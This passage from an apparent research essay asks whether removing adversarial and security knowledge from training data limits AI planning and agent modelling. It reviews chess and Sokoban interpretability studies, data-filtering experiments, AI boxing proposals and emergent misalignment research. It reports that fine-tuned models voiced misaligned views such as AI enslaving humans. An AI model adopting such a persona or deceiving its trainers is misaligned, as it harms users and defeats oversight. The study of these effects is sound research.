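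Spielman and Teng's smoothed analysis lies between the average and the worst case. If T(A) is the number of steps on the adversary's data A, and G is the random noise added to it, with standard deviation σ, the smoothed cost is

max over A of E[T(A + G)],

with the data scaled so that σ has the same meaning for every problem. When σ is zero this is the worst case, and when σ is very large the noise drowns out the adversary's choice. Spielman and Teng's bound was polynomial but enormous, and grew like σ⁻³⁰. Reducing the noise by a factor of 100 multiplied it by 10⁶⁰. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, found a version of the simplex method whose bound grows like σ^(−1/2), so the same reduction multiplies it by 10. They also proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, no simplex method can depend less on the noise.

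Random errors also turn the many zeros in a factory's problem into small nonzero numbers, so smoothed problems don't look much like real ones either. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025) therefore proposes modeling the software as well as the data. Programs used in practice rescale their inputs and allow tiny violations of the constraints. Under assumptions based on such features, the simplex method again takes polynomial time.

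A strict total cut would remove smoothed analysis, whose definition still begins with a maximum over everything the adversary could choose. Only a fully average-case model removes the adversary, and it requires knowing the distribution of the inputs. Engineers may know this for sensor noise or last year's orders, but programs usually pass their results to other programs. The maximum-flow algorithm showed how quickly this can invalidate an assumption about randomness, since each answer from its data structure changed the next query. Worst-case guarantees can be combined without knowing what data passes between the programs. An airbag also needs them, since a controller that responds quickly on average may still be late in a crash. Average-case analysis could replace part of what the total cut removes, mainly predictions of ordinary running time, but not the guarantees that let engineers build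 large systems from separate parts.

### Software that strangers will use

The greatest practical loss under the field cut would be in programming. Suppose a dental clinic asks an AI with no knowledge of security to write its booking website. Patients type a surname to find their appointments, and the program puts the surname between apostrophes in a database query. A patient named O'Brien gets an error, because the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name. An attacker can use the same mistake to add commands, perhaps one that returns every patient's records. The AI could avoid this flaw without thinking of attackers by making the database treat anything typed as a surname as plain text, and complaints from patients like O'Brien would give it a reason to do so.

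Some other flaws never appear in honest use. After logging in, patient 17 might see her records at a web address that ends in 17. If she changes the number to 18 and the server doesn't check who is asking, she sees someone else's. No link leads there, so tests based on normal use would pass. A login page that accepts unlimited guesses also works for everyone who knows their code, but someone who can try 100 six-digit codes a second will have tried every possible code in less than three hours.

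A security engineer could give the AI a list of requirements to prove, and for familiar products such as booking sites, a good list might prevent most break-ins. A list would be less useful for a new kind of product, because nobody yet knows what attackers will try. The clinic could also have a second AI, trained in security, review the code. That would restore much of the protection, but the developers would have to control an AI with the knowledge they wanted to exclude.

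AI doesn't automatically write secure code even without the exclusion. The January 2026 security listings include papers on making AI-generated code more secure and on the security of changes that AI agents submit to the code-sharing site GitHub. Now that attackers use AI to find flaws faster, an AI without knowledge of what they look for would be a poor choice for writing any software exposed to the internet.

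The narrow cut would do less damage here. An AI that knows about attacks but not about people could still limit login attempts and check who is asking for a record. It would be weakest on rules that depend on how staff behave, such as password rules.

How much an AI would lose from cutting the field therefore depends on what the AI is for. One that predicts protein structures on an isolated computer deals with no strangers and would lose very little. But useful code is often reused in other settings. If the AI writes a program that reads protein files, a laboratory may later put it on a public website where anyone can upload a file. A proof of memory safety would still protect the laboratory from some malicious files, but not from one that makes the program run for a week.

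## Does training without opponents stop an AI from planning or modelling agents?

An AI that knows nothing about attackers and bidders is much less useful, so developers who build one would want some safety in return. They would hope that it doesn't model agents or search internally for ways to reach a goal, but it could do either without the other. Researchers have looked for both agent models and plans inside small networks that play board games or solve puzzles, where they can compare what a network represents with the actual position.

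### Skill ratings that nobody supplied

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) trained a language model on written records of 16 million human games from the chess site Lichess. A record starts with text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the model's only task was to predict the next character. It received no rules, no picture of the board and no information about the players. It still learned to play legal moves 99.8% of the time.

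Karvonen then used a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from the numbers inside a network, to tell whether a player's rating was below 1550 or above 2050. The best probe was right 90.5% of the time. A probe on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, was right 69.3% of the time, presumably because even random calculations preserve some clues from the text. The gap of 21 percentage points is therefore a better measure of what training added than the 90.5% alone.

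A probe can also find information that the network never uses, so Karvonen changed the information and watched how the network played. One test represented skill as the difference between the network's average internal state over 2,000 games between strong players and its average over 2,000 games between weak players. Adding this difference to the internal state while the network chose its moves raised its win rate against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Subtracting the difference cut the win rate to 11.9%.

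Adding skill helped much more in games that began with 20 random moves. The network won 16.7% of these without added skill and 43.2% with it. Karvonen attributes this to the network treating the random moves as a sign of weak players and predicting that they will keep playing badly. The improvement is stronger evidence than the drop to 11.9%, because almost any damage to a network can make it play worse but rarely makes it play better.

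The network therefore represents a player's skill and uses it to predict the player's moves. This is a modest kind of agent modelling, since the experiment shows only that the network represents skill, not beliefs or goals. Chess does have an opponent, but the network was not trained to win. It learned about skill because its data came from people of different ability, and a good guess about the player improves the next prediction. The same is probably true in mathematics, where a student's proof is more likely than a professor's to go wrong in the next line, so a model can predict proofs better by inferring who is writing.

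### A model that predicts mistakes

Maia-2, a network that predicts human chess moves, receives both players' ratings as input, in 11 categories from below 1100 to at least 2000. Its designers thus built the agent model in, so the network doesn't have to work out how good the players are. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied what the rating changes inside the network in *Playing Dumb*. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones.

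At a low rating, Maia-2 might not detect that a queen is under attack, or it might detect the attack and predict that the player will overlook it. Jiao and colleagues trained probes for 172 chess concepts, including threats to particular pieces, and the probes were about 96% accurate at every rating. The researchers then retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into a move and contains 8.2% of its parameters. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%.

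Part of that increase may be new learning. The researchers trained a separate last layer for each concept, and these layers lost much of their gain on positions that involved other concepts. But they left the rest of the network unchanged, so most of what it needed to find the best move must already have been there. Maia-2 seems to represent the position separately from what a weak player will do in it, so judging the model by the moves it predicts for low-rated players would underestimate it.

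AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Earlier work still found human concepts in it, and *Increasing Skill Level* and similar chess studies build on that work.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) gives the example of the advantage of keeping both bishops, which became clearest in AlphaZero's middle and late layers near the end of training. A network can learn this from chess itself, because two bishops help whoever has them. Self-play includes no examples of club players' mistakes, so AlphaZero had no comparable way to learn about human error.

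### Looking ahead in chess

Chess networks also provide evidence about internal search. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches possible continuations. Without that program, the network picks a move in a single pass and still reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the network itself looks ahead.

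The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to the square g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight.

Leela keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, which makes this possible to test. The researchers changed a small detail of the position, such as where one piece stood, to make the knight move weaker. They ran Leela on both boards, then copied the numbers for a single square from the changed board into the run on the original one. In the tenth layer, doing this to the square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of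 50% to 13%. Doing it to the most influential of the ordinary squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

They also found a component that often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Setting one number in it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, though the network has about 1.5 million numbers of the same kind. A probe identified the square of the third move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

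The square of the opponent's reply had no such special influence. Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest the reply was usually obvious in these puzzles. Leela's training games came from self-play, so it could learn to prepare for good replies without learning anything about a particular opponent.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The evidence weakens for later moves, and the seventh appears to be close to the limit. Cruz also studied 609 positions in which Leela was split about evenly between two first moves. Disturbing the square of a later move in one line often made Leela favour the other line. This matters because a search has to compare alternatives, and Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line of play.

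### The case for pattern recognition

Critics reply that Leela may only recognize patterns that span several moves. A network could learn that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when a rook can reach h4. The numbers for h4 would then influence the choice of the knight move, and a probe could find h4 in them, even though the network never worked through the moves. A set of such patterns would take many examples to learn and would transfer poorly to unusual positions, unlike a general procedure for calculating moves.

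One critic tested this on 1,895 composed chess problems, which look unlike ordinary games and have one winning move each. A player who calculates should find long mates harder than short ones, and should become confident after finding one. Leela found the first move of long mates more often than that of short ones. It also estimated White's chance of winning at only about 40% when it chose the right move, and about 30% when it didn't. But these problems are very hard, so many of the correct first moves may have been lucky guesses. If so, the test gives little evidence about puzzles that Leela is better at.

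A later experiment shows that poor answers don't rule out look-ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer gave the solution but the final output did not. Nearly half of these ended in checkmate. The tests for look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles and on solved ones, although the probe's accuracy was lower on these, at up to 79%.

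The late layers tended to replace sacrifices and checks with quieter moves. When the researchers adjusted Leela's internal state to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. They also checked that Leela's training method would have rewarded the correct move in almost every case. Leela seems to have rejected correct lines of play because of a caution that helps it in ordinary games.

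However, Sandmann and colleagues used the same look-ahead tests as before, and a network that recognizes long patterns might pass them too. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) offers a way to make progress by following the features behind a chosen move through all the network's layers. For now, the evidence supports the claim that Leela represents future moves and uses them in some hard positions. It doesn't establish that Leela runs a general search, or how much of its strength depends on looking ahead.

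### Planning in a puzzle with no opponent

Sokoban is a better test of whether planning requires an opponent, because it has only one player. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small warehouse but can't pull them, so a single push into a corner can make a level impossible. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

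Several teams have studied a type of network that learns Sokoban by trial and error. It earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and loses 0.1 per step. Nobody gives it a planning program or tells it how a move will change the board. A computer generates the levels, so the training data contains no human play whose habits it could learn.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that such a network plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on them. For each square, their probes could read off the direction in which the network would later push a box. Together, these directions formed routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and the network sometimes abandoned a blocked route for a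 longer one. The routes became more accurate when the researchers gave the network extra time before its first move.

To test whether the routes guide behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short way and a long way to the goal, and altered the network's internal state to represent the long way. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the longer walk 98.8% of the time and pushed a box along the longer route 80.6% of the time. Random changes of similar size had the same effect 27.8% and 4.1% of the time, respectively.

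In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on standard difficult levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. When they changed the planned direction at a box's square, the box went the chosen way 49.3% of the time. The figure was 82.5% when they counted success in any one of the three other directions as enough, provided that the push didn't obviously ruin the level.

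They also explained why the player sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level, although each step lowers its score. The network appears to have learned to use the extra steps to continue its calculations. The plan improves faster during these circles than at other times, and forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start removes about 75% of the early circles.

Taufeeque and colleagues also considered whether the network searches, which they defined as producing several plans, evaluating them and selecting the one with the highest value. They found no sign of such values and concluded, with low confidence, that it does not.

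### How the Sokoban network builds a route

A year later, a team with several of the same members gave a different answer. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how the network's weights produce a plan. The network stores grids of numbers that match the board, and many of these grids stand for a direction. A high number in a "right" grid means that a box on that square will go right. The plan develops in four ways:

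1. High numbers appear next to boxes and targets, as the beginnings of routes.
2. The weights extend each route a little at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets.
3. If a route hits a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it, which lets another route take over.
4. If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Erasing what 59 of these grids had stored from earlier steps cut the network's success rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 grids that didn't seem to hold plans cut it by 10.5%. The researchers also used their account to improve the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. After they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level. Patterns memorized from small boards would be unlikely to work on a level that large, so the case for a general procedure is stronger here than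 in chess.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer and treat the strength of a route as its learned measure of value. Unlike the training reward, this measure leaves out the penalty for each step. The network still tends to select short routes, but only because they connect a box to a target sooner. Knowing this, the researchers could make it take the longer of two paths.

The network fits the search part of Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer well, since it develops competing routes and keeps one. Whether it also represents an objective, as the definition requires, is more debatable, because its preference among routes comes partly from how fast they grow. But even on a strict reading of the definition, the network plans many steps ahead in a world without opponents and acts on those plans.

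### What the experiments leave open

Removing opponents from training doesn't reliably prevent planning. The single-player puzzle Sokoban rewards planning because mistakes can be permanent and a good push may help only much later. Many tasks in science and engineering, such as scheduling a factory or choosing the steps of a chemical synthesis, have the same features. Removing opponents doesn't reliably prevent agent modelling either, if people wrote the training data.

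Opponents could still make planning more likely, or help it carry over to other tasks. Hubinger's suggestion that modelling agents makes a model more agentic concerns this kind of increase, which the Sokoban results don't test. Comparing Leela with the Sokoban networks wouldn't test it either, because they differ in design and training as well as in game. A fairer experiment would train identical networks on two versions of one puzzle, one where boxes sometimes slide at random and one where a second player slides them to cause trouble. Researchers could then compare how far ahead each network plans and whether the planning carries over to a new puzzle.

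It is also uncertain how far the results extend beyond small networks. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in a network with a different design, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. A language model's written plan is weak evidence of internal search. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a language model trained on a game with a three-by-three board. The model once wrote that the board had two O's and one empty square, when it had one O and six empty squares, and still chose an optimal move. Its written reasoning can't have been a faithful account of how it found the move.

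The largest gap is between planning inside a puzzle and having an objective about the world. The Sokoban network plans how to move boxes on a grid. Its input contains nothing about the computer it runs on or the people who train it, so it lacks the knowledge of its trainers that deceptive alignment requires. An AI that designs computer chips or runs a laboratory would plan about real objects and might learn a lot about its own hardware. None of these experiments shows whether such an AI's objectives would stay within its task.

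## Can this subject matter be kept out of an AI's training?

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Developers have trouble removing knowledge of a topic once the model has learned it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can undo the effects of existing methods for suppressing such knowledge. Developers who want an AI to know nothing about opponents would do better to delete the relevant text before pretraining.

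Developers already keep some material out of training data. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed duplicates, sexually explicit content and sensitive personal data, and they plan further filters for individual harms.

### Choosing a threshold

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents, so developers use a classifier, a small model that scores how likely each document is to be about the unwanted topic. They then delete every document that scores above a threshold.

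Suppose a collection has a million documents, of which 10,000 are about security. A threshold of 0.5 might catch 90% of the security documents and, by mistake, 2% of the others (these percentages are invented). The developers would then delete 9,000 security documents and 19,800 documents they wanted to keep, and 1,000 security documents would remain. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 might leave only 100 security documents but delete 8% of the others, or 79,200 harmless documents.

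### A model that never learned the topic

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering out biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To measure the result safely, they asked the models about related but harmless facts.

Their filter had two stages. The first searched the pretraining documents for key terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the topic. About 8% of the pretraining documents contained enough of these terms to go on to the second stage, where a classifier reviewed them. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

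The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted every document that the word list flagged. This removed 9.4% of the documents in the last phase of training, compared with 5.0% when the classifier determined which flagged documents to remove. The classifier therefore labeled nearly half of the flagged documents in that phase as harmless.

When the filtered models had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance on the target topic. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of performance on unrelated subjects. They then tried to teach the topic to the finished models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the models with other safeguards withstood. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of a topic.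 Even training on Wikipedia articles soon made circuit breaking ineffective, but it had no such effect on the filtered models.

The filter did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading the summary of a particular paper. When the prompt included the summary, the filtered models did well. A user could likewise paste a chapter on attacking websites into the prompt of an AI trained without any text about security, and an AI with a search tool could find the chapter on its own. Circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use supplied text, but no defence withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

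These were small models by current standards, and the tests measured factual recall, not whether anyone could carry out a dangerous project. Some of their resistance to retraining may also depend on how hard it is to find good training text. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Someone who wanted to teach a model about computer security could start with free textbooks and MITRE's public catalogue of attacks.

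### Filtering words instead of documents

A biography of a chemist may contain two paragraphs about her illness. A filter that works on whole documents has to either delete the chemistry along with the medicine or keep both. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, avoid this choice by labelling individual tokens. The labelled tokens either stay in the text without the model being trained to predict them, or are replaced with a placeholder.

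Researchers tried to remove medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters while keeping their knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens from the training data did less damage to biology than filtering whole documents. With token filtering, the largest model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing. With document filtering, the factor was only about 30. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging for their use on much larger models.

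The models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, although developers might worry that a model ignorant of medicine could not learn to recognize such questions.

Developers may have an alternative to deletion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on what networks compute internally, describes a finding that a model trained on one task well before another may store the two in separable parts of the network, which makes later training to refuse one of them more precise. Developers could try teaching ordinary programming first and security afterwards.

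### Why computer science is a hard case

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. The biology they removed is the first kind, because a model cannot infer which mutations appeared in a particular virus experiment, and few web pages mention them.

Security knowledge is much more widely spread. One line in the dental clinic's booking program compares the logged-in patient's number with the number on the record, and it contains no word that a filter would look for. Next to it, a programmer may have written "don't trust the number in the address", and someone may have filed a bug report that customers can see each other's invoices. A word list would also catch a lot of harmless text. A "key" also identifies a row in a database, a "token" is also a unit that a compiler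 reads, and an "adversary" may be part of a proof of a lower bound for sorting.

A model can learn from small scraps of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, picked up basic French although its developers had trained it on English documents, some of which quoted a few words of French. A model could learn about security in the same way from scattered remarks about attackers.

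A token filter could remove the remarks, but filtering the line that compares the two patient numbers could leave the clinic with an insecure website. If the filter deletes the line, the model learns from a program that shows any patient's records to anyone. If the line stays visible but the model is not trained to predict it, the model gets no practice in writing such checks.

A capable model could also work out some of the missing material itself. Zero-sum games are linear programs, so a model that can solve linear programs can find the equilibrium of matching pennies from its payoffs without having read any game theory. A strong model could probably rediscover the minimax theorem if a task required it.

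But nobody could deduce from mathematics alone that students in a hide-and-seek experiment favour the third box. By the three-way test, a filter has the best chance of removing psychology, or at least particular facts about how people choose. It has less chance of removing the idea of a goal, and almost no chance of removing statements that begin "for every input".

### Inputs that aliens might have written

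The LessWrong post *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* describes a proposal by the researcher David Dalrymple, known online as Davidad, for a much stricter test than whether a document mentions a topic. Developers would give an AI only inputs that would be equally likely in another universe, where atoms obeyed different laws and octopus-like minds with a different chemistry had built the AI. The developers would also run it without a clock, a network connection or a source of random numbers, so that it could not learn about our world in other ways.

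Games of Go that a program plays against itself pass this test, but records of human games fail because they reflect human habits. In computer science, a random list of numbers to sort would pass, while a Python program would fail because its commands are English words. It is less clear whether theorems would pass. A commenter on the post argues that an AI would probably learn something about human technology and psychology even from abstract problems, through their format and the range of subjects they cover.

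Dalrymple's criterion does not exclude opponents, however. Octopuses that compete with one another could have ciphers, auctions and games, and Go is a contest. The criterion would address Kumar and Garrabrant's worries about models of humans, but an AI trained entirely under it could still learn a great deal about agents in general.

The post's main claim is that such a sandbox would reduce the AI's performance little or not at all. Another commenter objects that this considers only how fast the AI runs and ignores how many tasks it can no longer do. To design a faster processor, for example, an AI would need to know how today's chip factories work, which tools are available and how compilers behave, and it would need an English description of what the processor has to do. The commenter thinks that at most a few narrow optimization problems would be the same in a universe with different physics.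 The post's author concedes that this might be a big concern, but still wants experiments to find out how much a confined AI could do.

The objection seems right for engineering. It is weaker for pure mathematics, where an AI could receive a statement in symbols and return a proof. But few developers now build mathematical AI without a language model, and a third commenter doubts that anyone could remove all the implicit information from the text needed to train one.

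### What insecure code teaches a model

Developers might instead keep computer security in the training data and hope that the model learns only about computers. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that this can go wrong. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a finished OpenAI model, which means they trained it further on a smaller dataset. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the data as 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with vulnerable code. The answers did not warn the user about the flaws.

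The fine-tuned model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that when a researcher asked the model for three philosophical thoughts, it replied that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% for eight selected questions and 6% for 48 that the researchers had registered in advance.

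In the most informative control, the answers contained the same vulnerable code, but the user had requested it for a security class. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that it also did not appear after training on secure code.

Later studies have reproduced the main effect in several models, but not all. When *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, deception increased the most, by 23 percentage points. The same paper cites a test in which insecure code produced no such misalignment in Qwen3-32B. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), alignment scores fell in all four models tested, including two much larger Qwen models.

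### Code or intent?

Since the code was nearly the same in the control, the model must have responded to something besides the code. It may have drawn a conclusion about the author. A programmer who gives a student flawed code as a class example is helping, while one who quietly gives it to a customer is careless or malicious. Pretraining has taught the model what else malicious people tend to say. The model may have inferred what kind of character it was supposed to be, much as a chess network inferred how strong the players were from their moves.

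Wang and colleagues found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

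Nadaf looked for the same kind of structure in a smaller model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model identical answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were the same, the difference in internal activity reflected how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf then blocked these patterns of activity during fine-tuning that would otherwise have made a model misaligned. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking random patterns changed nothing.

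Two of Nadaf's results make the explanation less certain. Blocking the patterns also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it removed more than a broad change of character. When Nadaf repeated the experiment with insecure code, the control did not work as it had in GPT-4o. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% when the code was for a class. The difference in intent did have a small effect in the first step of training, where insecure code pushed the model somewhat harder toward misaligned answers.

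*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead proposes that narrow fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training. This cannot fully explain the effect, because Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o never trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Overall, the evidence favours the view that GPT-4o makes an inference about the author, but it is much weaker for small models.

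A filter that looks only at code would treat Betley and colleagues' two datasets alike, although they had very different effects. Removing computer security would not solve the problem either, because Wang and colleagues produced broad misalignment with deliberately wrong answers in other subjects, including mathematics and science, and these had a stronger effect than insecure code. Honest mistakes seem less dangerous. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people, the fine-tuned models became broadly misaligned only if they were also slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. For insecure code, 200 harmless examples were enough to fully suppress the misalignment.

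Developers could have another AI write the training data instead of people, but that data can carry traits that no reader would notice. *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) reports on research in which models trained on other models' data picked up traits ranging from a liking for owls to violent tendencies. The data never mentioned violence, so a filter for violent content would have removed nothing.

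### Opponents in the training method

Even if the training data is perfectly clean, the training method can introduce an opponent. Suppose developers run out of good mathematics problems and train one model to set problems for another. The solver gets a reward for each correct proof. If it solves a problem in a share s of its attempts, the setter gets a reward of 1 − s, unless s is 0, in which case the setter gets nothing. This exception removes the reward for asking for proofs of false statements.

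Suppose the solver succeeds on 90% of attempts at one kind of algebra problem and 20% at one kind of geometry problem. The setter then earns 0.1 for the algebra problem and 0.8 for the geometry problem, so it is rewarded for learning what the solver is bad at. This is agent modelling, which the setter can learn from mathematics alone. It counts as a psychology in the three-way test, although no human is involved.

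The developers could discard the setter after training and keep only the solver, which sees each problem before it answers and has little need to predict the setter. But if a single network both sets and solves the problems, the system they keep will have practised finding another system's weaknesses. A simpler program could set the problems instead, for example by picking ones from a fixed list that the solver has recently got right about half the time. This needs only a table of past results.

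Grading can introduce an agent too. If a language model grades the proofs, the solver can earn rewards by learning which gaps the grader overlooks. Using proof-checking software instead removes this agent, but the software accepts only mathematics written in a formal language. Someone has to translate each problem first, and a mistake in the translation can lead the solver to prove the wrong theorem.
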